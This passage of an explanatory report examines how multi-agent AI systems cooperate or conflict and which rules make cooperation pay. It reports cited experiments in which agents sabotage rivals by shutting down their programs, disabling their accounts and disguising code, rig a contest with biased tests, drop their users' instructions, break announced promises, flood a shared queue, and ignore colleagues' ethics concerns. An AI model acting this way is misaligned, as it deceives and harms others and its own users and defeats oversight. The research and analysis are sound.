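With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 faults using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the 266 were outside the areas the separate agents were told to search. Anthropic judges that, within those areas, the two groups found a similar number of faults per token.

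Only 12 faults were on both lists, so the separate agents found nine that the larger team had missed, even though the team used four times as many tokens. A designer who cares about coverage could reasonably use both methods. However, the result is weak evidence about goals, since all the agents were looking for the same thing. The separate agents searched different places because someone had assigned those places to them.

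Without such an assignment, copies of one model may not differ much. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to work together, but each also had to create something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to one another and chosen differently.

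An older simulation shows more directly that agents can share too much. *On the advantages of non-cooperative behavior in agent populations* (2005) simulates agents that look for scattered rewards and can broadcast a reward's position to their neighbours. It varies how well this help gets through and measures how long the group takes to collect everything. The group finished fastest at an intermediate level of help, which depended on the numbers of agents and reward sites. The paper compares this with ants that fail to follow directions to a known food source and sometimes discover a new one as they wander. Earlier simulations found that such mistakes increased the colony's total intake of scattered food.

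The simulation measured the agents' performance by the group's collection time and varied only how much they shared, so the agents were not selfish, despite the paper's title. A designer who wants wider exploration can therefore keep a collective goal and limit sharing, assign agents different areas, or reward each agent individually for what it adds.

### When a shared goal leaves people out

A team can share a goal and still harm people outside the team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents that ran on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents wrote proposals for a consultancy's clients, based on cases in which American regulators had alleged unlawful conduct, such as discriminatory lending by a bank seeking higher profits. In two more tasks, the agents wrote software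 to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

Each result received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. The ethics score for the software depended on how much misinformation it recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. For the ethics score of the proposals, a language model judged how well they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

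| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams served the business better than single agents but did worse on ethics in all three settings. The single agents refused unethical requests more often, but this accounts for only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and was unchanged in the third. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models, although GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both designs and GPT-5-Mini's agents had trouble sending messages in the right format.

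The teams and the single agents had the same tasks, so the goal doesn't explain the difference. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that it came from dividing the work. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

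*Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested five Claude models on the software tasks. A manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The sepsis task required them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both. Even treating only the 27 cases needed to reach 95% out of 100 patients, at $4,000 each, and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which aim to sacrifice.

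Teams built on Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most 5 for the two weaker models. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its behaviour when working alone predicted well how a team of its copies would behave.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they had noticed it. The table shows how much each design improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of that improvement these three behaviours explain statistically.

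| Design | More sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 31.8 | 62% |

One of the eight coding agents, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to achieve. This document seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work without making them test more. The gain from the group chat was small enough to be due to chance.

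Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The lead and the document together were the most reliable combination, but Opus 4.6 teams using it were still 8 points behind on the news task. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was also weaker on that task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

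The study treats a single agent's choice as the standard for a team. A safer score on the sepsis task also meant treating more patients at greater expense, and a hospital might prefer a different balance. But it would presumably still want the agents to test the program before settling on a balance. The lead agent's behavior also supports dividing some goals within a team, because it pursued safety when the other agents had treated that as someone else's job.

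### When nothing settles a conflict

Individual goals can cause serious problems if users give their agents incompatible instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some, one agent won by force before backing down. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

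In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see whose version performed best. The agent using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the damage, but a loyal agent should let its user decide whether to concede.

Agents can get in one another's way even without contradictory instructions. In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

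Neither experiment compared these agents with ones that had a collective goal. Such a goal might have prevented the sabotage, but it could not have determined which programming language the users should adopt. Someone with authority over the program had to choose. For the queue, a simple limit on requests might have been enough, even if the agents were entirely selfish.

### Whose welfare counts as the collective's

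Before giving agents a collective goal, a designer has to decide who belongs to the collective. In the example with three sellers, fully collective agents, whose altruism weight is 1, would charge $20 if the collective consisted of the sellers and $10 if it consisted of the customers. If it included both, they would accept any price from $10 to $13, because the total is the same at all of those prices.

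The last answer also shows that choosing the members may not be enough, because moving the price from $10 to $13 shifts $90 from customers to sellers without changing the total. A designer who cares who gets the money has to include that in the goal.

The designer can start with the list of outsiders from the earlier diagnosis and add some of them to the group, such as the customers of a company's own agents. For others, a fixed limit may work better than counting their interests in the total. A hospital might require its software to catch a certain share of sepsis cases, so that savings elsewhere could not make up for missing more of them. The instructions must then leave enough money to meet that requirement.

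Agents don't have to consider the interests of everyone the system's designer considers. The designer of a marketplace can choose rules that benefit buyers and sellers together, and ban private channels between sellers, while each agent bargains only for its own user.

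## Making cooperation pay for agents with individual goals

The operator of a marketplace or a shared server can set rules under which an agent serving only its own user does best by cooperating, even though the operator usually can't change the agents' goals. Take the earlier game, in which pausing a job lowers the payoff to an agent's own user by 2 and raises another user's by 5. Two selfish agents never pause, so each gets 0, although each would get 3 if both paused.

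In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of rule for such dilemmas: repeated dealings, reputation, contracts and mediators. They prove that each kind can make cooperation an equilibrium for selfish agents. For repeated dealings and reputation, this holds when further rounds are likely enough. However, it is still an equilibrium for every agent to refuse to cooperate, so the agents have to find the better one.

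### Repeated dealings

Suppose the same two agents play the pausing game repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Each agent pauses until the other fails to, and never pauses again after that. They can expect to play 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so an agent that keeps cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ) on average. An agent that stops cooperating earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore pays when

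3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.4

If cooperating lowers an agent's utility by c and raises its partner's by b, a selfish agent needs a probability of at least c/b of meeting its partner again to have reason to cooperate. The altruism weight needed to make an agent pause in a single round is also c/b. A selfish agent that is likely to meet its partner again therefore has as much reason to cooperate as a partly altruistic agent that never will.

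Agents with individual goals will cooperate over repeated rounds only if they recognise each other, can see what the other did and don't know which round will be the last. If both knew that the tenth round was the last, neither would cooperate in it. They would then have nothing to lose by refusing to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

Under the unforgiving rule above, a single mistake, such as a lost message, ends cooperation for good. *Tit-for-tat*, in which an agent copies its partner's last move, lets a partner restore cooperation and has the same threshold in this game. Reciprocity also works poorly in large groups, because an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone else.

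### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still cooperate if each new partner sees a record of their past behavior. Then an agent that refuses to pause loses help from agents it hasn't met. This requires accurate records. It also requires lasting identities, because otherwise an agent can escape a bad record by rejoining under a new name.

A record of actions alone can also mislead. If an agent refuses to help a known free-rider, its next partner may see only the refusal and treat it as a free-rider too. If the agent helps in order to protect its record, the free-rider escapes punishment. In theory, the record should therefore also show how the agent's past partners had behaved.

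### Contracts

Suppose the two agents sign a contract under which any agent that doesn't pause pays the other 3. If its partner pauses, an agent now earns 3 by pausing and 5 − 3 = 2 by not pausing. If its partner doesn't pause, it earns −2 + 3 = 1 by pausing and 0 by not pausing, since the two payments cancel out. Pausing is best in both cases, as it would be with any payment above 2. When both agents pause, neither pays anything.

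Someone has to verify what each agent did and collect the payment, and the users must be willing to settle in money. The contract should also take effect only if both agents agree to it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that payments that each agent can commit to on its own don't produce cooperation in this kind of game.

Promises are much weaker without enforcement. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested language models that announced their plans publicly before acting. In one fishing game with three agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced it would catch no fish, then caught five. It reasoned that the others had caught none, so it could take five without exceeding the lake's limit of nine.

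### Mediators

A *mediator* acts for any agent that hands over its decision, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the pausing game, the plan could be to pause both jobs if both agents join, and to pause neither if only one does. If its partner joins, an agent earns 3 by joining and 0 by staying out. Joining carries no risk, because if the partner stays out, the agent earns the same as it would by never pausing.

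A mediator resembles the coordinator from the earlier comparison, but each user can decline its services. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that plans routes centrally for the drivers who use it.

The agents must trust the mediator to follow its plan, and the plan is harder to write for a large group. In a group of 100, one holdout can prevent cooperation if the mediator requires every agent to join, but if it goes ahead with 90, the other ten can free-ride.

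### Which rules worked for language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested these rules on six models, each instructed to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played four social dilemmas against one another in every combination. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a version, the group voted, and the agents then decided whether to accept the winning proposal.

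The payoffs in the table are on the same scale for all four dilemmas, where 0% is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 100% is the payoff when everyone does. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Rule | Average payoff | Payoff after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including past partners' histories | 23% | Not calculated |
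| Reputation, recent partners' actions only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated dealings | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a rule, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated often, and it lost out to the others. Under the three best rules, switching removed the models that handled the rule badly. GPT-4o and Qwen, for example, often failed to hand their decisions to a mediator even when it was in their interest. The last column therefore applies better to markets where users notice poor results and switch agents than to markets where they don't.

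Reputation did badly because a good record did little to make the models cooperate. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Fuller histories, which should help in theory, made the results worse. A marketplace designer shouldn't assume that agents will reward good behaviour just because they can see it.

Contracts did best overall but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude earned 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous. Each combination ran only three times, so the figures for individual models are much less certain than the averages.

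### Tolls

In Pigou's two-road example, when a share x of drivers use the second road, each one spends x hours on it and adds another x hours to the others' total delay. If the operator charges a toll worth x hours, a selfish driver there faces

own delay + toll = x + x = 2x

A fully altruistic driver would perceive this same cost, so the toll leads selfish drivers to the best plan, in which half of them take each road and the average delay is 0.75 hours instead of 1.

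The drivers don't automatically benefit, though. Those on the second road spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half-hour, so they are no better off than before. If the operator divides the revenue equally among all the drivers, each gains the equivalent of a quarter of an hour.

A toll can fail if some agents ignore it, either because nobody can charge them or because their instructions mention only time. In Pigou's example, the average delay stays at 0.75 hours until more than half of the drivers ignore the toll, and even if they all do, it only returns to 1 hour.

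A toll that only some drivers respond to works less well in the three-link network from the earlier section on mixed populations. If everyone responds, the total delay stays at about 0.5. If only the half that can use link 1 responds, those drivers behave like the altruists in the earlier example, and the total rises to 0.745. An operator that can't charge everyone should therefore check what the others will do before charging anyone.

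To set the right toll, the operator also has to measure the current load and how steeply delays rise with it. Because users pay in money, a wealthy user with a trivial task may keep using the fast server while a poorer user with an urgent task gives it up.

### Quotas and shared stocks

A quota limits each agent's use directly, so it doesn't depend on the agent responding to a price. Someone has to know how much use the resource can sustain, identify who is using it and be able to refuse further use. An equal quota can also be wasteful. Giving each researcher a quarter of the cluster's budget might leave Nadia short while Omar's agent uses his share for dashboard checks. Letting agents trade unused quota would help.

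*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could limit their use of a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles each month up to that limit, so they can catch 50 tons a month forever, or ten each. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions apply the same mathematics to a pasture and a polluted river. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

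Even the best model, GPT-4o, prevented collapse in only about half of its runs, and most of the others never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted fell from 53% to 33% and the average catch nearly halved. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they could not force it to.

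Some of these failures came from poor foresight, which better information can correct. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini agents ruined the fishery in the first month. Agents using the same model kept it going for all 12 months after the researchers told them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This information didn't change the agents' goal or limit what they could take.

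Later models do better among equals, at least in an easier game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave four agents a pool of $120 that doubled after each round, up to a maximum of $120. Agents also received income from whatever they left in the pool, so taking an extra $3 gained an agent only 0.25 points in that round. In two versions, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" could take at most $30 a round, like everyone else, while a "king" could take everything that was left. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

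| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The boss and the king differ mainly in the limit on what they can take, so GPT-5's results suggest how much an enforced quota can matter. The limit was loose enough that four agents taking $30 each would have emptied the pool in one round, so the groups that survived must also have restrained themselves.

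Groups can also set their own limits. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write rules as short programs and vote on them, and software enforced the rules that passed. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to survive. The agents most often proposed catch limits. Eight models from 2025 and 2026 each played five runs of every version.

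When the lake could supply enough for everyone, groups with enforceable rules got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups without them. The difference is suggestive but not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake's sustainable catch fell to 28 units, no quota could supply the 35 units the five agents needed, and the success rates fell to 2.5% and 0%. Adding a starting reserve of 100 units, which the agents had to vote to distribute, raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all but one of the successful groups kept all five members.

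Rules can help even without enforcement. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. The winning leader set an agenda, but each agent still chose its own catch. Elected leadership increased survival time by 129% and the group's total gains by 55%.

### File sharing and internet traffic

Two systems built for human users show how well voluntary cooperation works at a larger scale. Gnutella was an early network that let people download files from one another's computers without having to share any themselves. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) sampled its traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, and that the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses to searches.

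Adar and Huberman warned that free-riding could cause peer-to-peer networks to collapse. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* disputes this, using mathematical models in which networks work well despite considerable free-riding. Copying a file doesn't use it up, so a few generous users can supply many others. They couldn't share a token budget this way, because each token can be spent only once. One remedy Adar and Huberman proposed was a market in which users buy and sell computing resources. A post by Declan on the Politech mailing list quotes this proposal and adds that a system called MojoNation was already trying it.

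BitTorrent, which appeared soon afterwards, uses reciprocity. It splits each file into pieces, and users downloading the same file get the pieces they lack from each other. Each user's program sends data mainly to the few others that have recently sent it data fastest. From time to time it also tries someone new, which lets newcomers get started and helps the program find better partners. A selfish user who wants a quick download therefore has a reason to upload. But this reason disappears once the download is complete, so the system still depends on some users staying to share the finished file.

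Internet congestion control relies more on goodwill. When too much data arrives at a link, the network drops some of it. Under TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, a sender that notices a loss cuts its rate sharply and then raises it gradually. Engineers introduced this in the late 1980s, after congestion had made parts of the early internet almost unusable. A sender that ignored the losses would take capacity from the others. If a link carries 100 units a second and one sender keeps sending 80, the others have to fit into the remaining 20. If two senders do this, the link drops 60 of every 160 units.

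The arrangement has probably lasted because most people use whatever their operating system supplies, so a small number of developers choose for nearly everyone. Its survival is good evidence for cooperative defaults, but much weaker evidence that agents will keep cooperating when each user tells them to get results faster. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had no such default. An operator can rely less on goodwill by giving each sender a separate queue, so that a sender that submits too much mostly delays itself.

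### Help that backfires

Features that help cooperative agents can make selfish ones do less. *Joint search with self-interested agents and the failure of cooperation enhancers* (Rochlin, Sarne and Mash, 2014) analyses agents that each spend resources to examine options and can all use the best one any of them finds. Adding agents, extending the deadline and reporting findings during the search all help fully cooperative agents. With selfish agents, each of these changes can reduce both individual and total benefit, because the agents leave more of the work to one another.

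For example, two agents might have two days to find a supplier. Each can check one supplier a day at a cost of $14, and each check has a 30% chance of finding a suitable one, which would be worth $100 to both users. The table shows the average gain per user, after costs.

| | Agents report only at the end | Agents report every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agents | $52 | $55 |
| Selfish agents | $52 | $49 |

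If the agents report only at the end, each keeps checking until it finds a supplier. There is a 49% chance that the other agent will find nothing, so each check is worth 30% × 49% × $100 = $14.70 to the agent's own user, slightly more than it costs. Evening reports save cooperative agents from checking again after one of them has succeeded.

But the reports also give a selfish agent a reason to wait. If the other agent searches on the first day, a second search that day is worth only $13.23, because the two of them will have another chance tomorrow. One agent therefore waits while the other searches, and they are more likely to end up with nothing. (There is another equilibrium, in which both decide at random whether to search on the first day. It averages $53, so reporting doesn't have to do harm.)

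Rochlin and colleagues suggest dividing self-interested searchers into smaller groups, or not letting them see one another's results until the end. Their analysis assumes agents always report truthfully, so the problem is effort, and better auditing wouldn't solve it.

### Teams that selfish agents form

Selfish agents may also choose to work together when a team produces more than its members would separately. Axtell (2002), in *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams*, models agents that divide their time between team work and free time. In the main version, doubling a team's total effort quadruples its output. The table shows the share of time each agent works in this model when all agents are identical and care equally about pay and free time.

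| Team size | Pay in proportion to effort | Equal pay | Best for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 52% | 17% | 67% |
| 100 | 50% | 2% | 67% |

With equal pay, an agent in a large team receives only a tiny share of what its extra effort produces, so it does very little. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, cite a stronger classic result by Holmström, in which every purely self-interested member shirks. Paying agents in proportion to their effort largely prevents this drop in effort, but it requires measuring what each agent puts in. Axtell points out that this is often difficult, as in a football team.

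When a team divides at least part of its pay equally, it also has a maximum stable size. Above that size, a small change in one agent's effort sets off adjustments by the others that never settle. Axtell's *The emergence of firms in a population of agents* simulates agents that can move to another team whenever they expect to do better there. A successful team attracts members, free-riding spreads as it grows, and agents leave for other teams until it declines.

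No team lasted in Axtell's simulation, but the distribution of team sizes stayed steady and resembled that of real firms. Temporary teams may be good enough for agents negotiating a bulk discount. A service that needs the same team next month would have to keep it small or pay members for their individual contributions.

### Agent economies and limits across organisations

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers markets where many AI agents trade with one another. It discusses auctions for dividing resources, and shared missions for directing agents towards collective goals.

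An auction can set a toll without the operator calculating it. Suppose one overnight slot on a cluster is worth $50 to Nadia, $30 to Viktor and $5 to Omar. Each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Nadia's agent wins and pays $30, which is what Viktor loses by not getting the slot. No agent gains by misstating its user's value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does.

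Agents could still agree to bid low, and a rich user could still outbid a needy one. Giving every user the same number of credits would deal with the second problem, and Omar could then save his for a night when his checks mattered.

*Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes an auction platform for agents, modelled on the automated bidding that places online advertisements. It includes components for tracking agents' performance and dividing the value they create together.

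Agents on a shared mission might earn a reward for correcting errors in a public database. If they split the reward equally, they have the same reason to free-ride as the members of Axtell's large teams. Rewarding each agent for what it adds, as difference rewards do, would give it a reason to work, provided someone can check the corrections.

*Virtual Agent Economies* also warns that what happens in such a market can spill over into the human economy. Since agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people often won't be able to supervise them as they trade, so safeguards have to be in place before trading starts.

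A company can enforce limits on its own agents but not on anyone else's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in their report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*: systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They argue that some failures arise between organisations, beyond the control of any one of them, and that preventing these failures takes shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action.

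Suppose a public data service can answer 60 requests a second, and ten companies each limit their agents to ten requests a second. Together they can send 100, even if every company keeps to its limit. If one company cuts its limit to six, the total can still reach 96, and that company has slowed its agents for almost no benefit. The service's operator could enforce a limit of six for each company, or all ten companies could agree to that limit and let someone check it. A limit on each account would not be enough if a company could open several accounts, so the operator also needs a reliable way to tell which company each agent works for.

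## Deciding who can set how cooperative an agent is

The operator of a public data service can cap an agent's requests, but someone else may decide how readily the agent gives way to others within that cap. Three settings matter most: how much weight the agent gives group welfare, whether it may share data, and what rule it follows when it clashes with another agent. The developer can fix each setting or leave it to the operator, the user or the agent itself.

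Whoever sets the altruism weight for an agent built on a language model has to put it into words. For example, a weight of 0.5 could become an instruction to give way whenever another user would gain at least twice as much as the agent's own user would lose.

### Four parties that could decide

| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every copy starts out the same, and users can't switch to a more selfish setting | Doesn't know the local users or resources, and may sell more agents by favouring the buyer |
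| Operator | Sees total demand and can apply one rule to everyone | May favour its own revenue or its biggest customers |
| User | Knows how much a job matters and what is private | Often gains from a selfish setting |
| Agent | Can adjust quickly as conditions change | Adjusts towards whatever score it learns from, and people may not notice |

Different parties can decide the three settings. A rule for clashes works only if both sides follow it. If Omar's agent settles clashes over tokens by who asked first and Nadia's by whose job matters more, each can assign the tokens to its own user. The operator should therefore set that rule. Users are better placed to decide on data sharing, because only Nadia knows whether she minds the others learning about her executives' review. It is hardest to decide who should set the weight on group welfare, because the user knows best what they would lose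 by giving way but also has the most to gain from a low weight.

If nobody else sets how cooperative an agent is, the model's developer in effect decides. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different companies and generations differ in how much they cooperate. An operator who upgrades to a newer model may therefore alter how the whole group behaves without changing any settings.

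Written instructions may also do less than users expect. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) suggests that personality prompts work best for shaping an agent's tone and social identity, while limits on autonomy and memory give more direct control over how active and exploratory it is. Those agents were posting on a social platform, so the finding may not apply to agents that share a budget. Still, an operator should check that an instruction to "be considerate" changes what an agent does as well as how it writes.

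Users and agents may decide the agent's configuration together. One user of an AI companion, interviewed for *A Life of Its Own* (2026), deleted many of her written instructions after the agent suggested that they were too controlling. She kept the right to intervene when it made errors with its tools or memory. Another user rarely interfered with her agent, whose freedom to post also let it decide what to reveal about her. She asked for a deletion and revision after it disclosed her occupation in a forum post.

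### How a free choice recreates the dilemma

Suppose two users each choose a setting for their own agent in the earlier game, where pausing lowers the payoff of the agent's own user by 2 and raises the other user's by 5. In the table, "unconditional" means that a cooperative agent always pauses. "Matching" means that each agent can see the other's setting, and a cooperative agent pauses only for another cooperative agent.

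| First user's setting | Second user's setting | Payoffs, unconditional | Payoffs, matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Cooperative | Selfish | (−2, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Selfish | Cooperative | (5, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Selfish | Selfish | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When cooperation is unconditional, the users face the same dilemma the agents did, so both choose the selfish setting and get 0. Letting them pick any altruism weight from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, because they could still choose one below the threshold of 0.4.

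Matching gives the same payoffs as the earlier mediator. A user who switches from mutual cooperation to the selfish setting loses 3, so mutual cooperation is stable.

Matching depends on agents reading one another's settings correctly. Suppose a selfish agent passes for a cooperative one with probability q, agents meet in random pairs, and a share x of users choose the cooperative setting. The average payoffs are then

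cooperative setting = 3x − 2q(1 − x)

selfish setting = 5qx

The cooperative setting does better than the selfish one when x, the share of users who choose it, is above 2q/(3(1 − q)), where q is how often selfish agents pass as cooperative. If q is 10%, the cooperative setting does better once about 7% of users choose it. That threshold rises to 29% of users if q is 30%, and to 67% if q is 50%. If q is above 60%, the selfish setting always does better.

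A user can also get around a visible setting by misinforming the agent. If an agent has a weight of 0.5 and its user claims that pausing costs 3 when it actually costs 2, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the agent stops pausing, although its published weight hasn't changed.

Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, found a similar dilemma when agents could share their earnings. In their introductory example, a coin is worth 2 to a blue agent and 1 to a yellow one. If both try to take it, each has an even chance of getting it, so the blue agent's expected earnings are 1 and the yellow agent's are 0.5. If the yellow agent stays back and the blue one gives it 0.75, both are better off, with 1.25 for the blue agent and 0.75 for the yellow one.

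The researchers then simulated 10, 50 and 100 agents in two artificial markets, where too much total production lowers everyone's reward. Some agents could share part of their reward equally among the others, and they varied how many agents did this. Total payoff rose with the number of sharers, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. But agents that kept everything earned more than the sharers.

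The simulation shows the temptation more clearly than it explains why agents would share at all. An agent loses every unit it gives away, and it can't make the gift conditional on what others do. The method also kept some random variation in the amounts and ruled out negative ones, so agents would share something even if sharing never benefited them. Shares that others can see may also reveal an agent's private motives, as Belzner and colleagues point out, and so may visible settings.

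### Deciding in advance

Users don't always choose the setting that benefits them most. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch tested this in 2019 with five experiments and 1,225 volunteers. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans each played with three other people. In each of ten rounds their car came to a stop, and they could turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half decided at the time, and half programmed a self-driving car in advance. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, however selfish or selfless they rated themselves.

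Carne summarises the other four experiments in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. Programming made short-term rewards less prominent in people's decisions, and the researchers suggest this is why they cooperated more. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram their cars during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract game without cars. Participants adjusted their programs to how others behaved. The team had expected machine representatives to make people more selfish, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

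Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game in which six players tried to avoid a shared loss. Each player started with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Everyone kept what they had left if the fund reached 120; otherwise, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it.

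| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents, chosen by people from five types | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents, customised by people | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

These differences are weak evidence by themselves. Agents reached the target in 20 of 23 groups and people in 8 of 12, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The participants' choices of agent are more informative. Compared with a model of how people play the game directly, the 90 people who chose from the five types more often picked an agent that always gave 4 or one that reciprocated, and less often picked one that gave nothing.

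This game also gives selfish people a reason to contribute. A player who gives 2 every round keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If the group would fail without those contributions, a player who gives nothing keeps 4 on average, because there is a 90% chance of losing all 40. In the pausing game, by contrast, a player never does better by cooperating in a single round.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because someone who has programmed an agent can't give in to temptation in round six or hold back because others did. But commitment can't be the whole explanation, since the effect de Melo found persisted when people could reprogram their agents. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite another experiment by de Melo, in which people behaved just as fairly when they listed their choices for every situation in advance, without being told to program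 an agent. Deciding in advance may therefore matter more than using a machine.

The benefits came with some drawbacks. Payoffs varied more between participants in all three versions with agents. Most people said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had customised an agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from the list.

### How the instruction interface affects honesty

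*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that delegating to a machine made people behave less honestly. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by inflating the numbers. The first study assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Both studies gave nearly the same results.

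| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The dial figure needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. Random choices would have classed just 14% of participants as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

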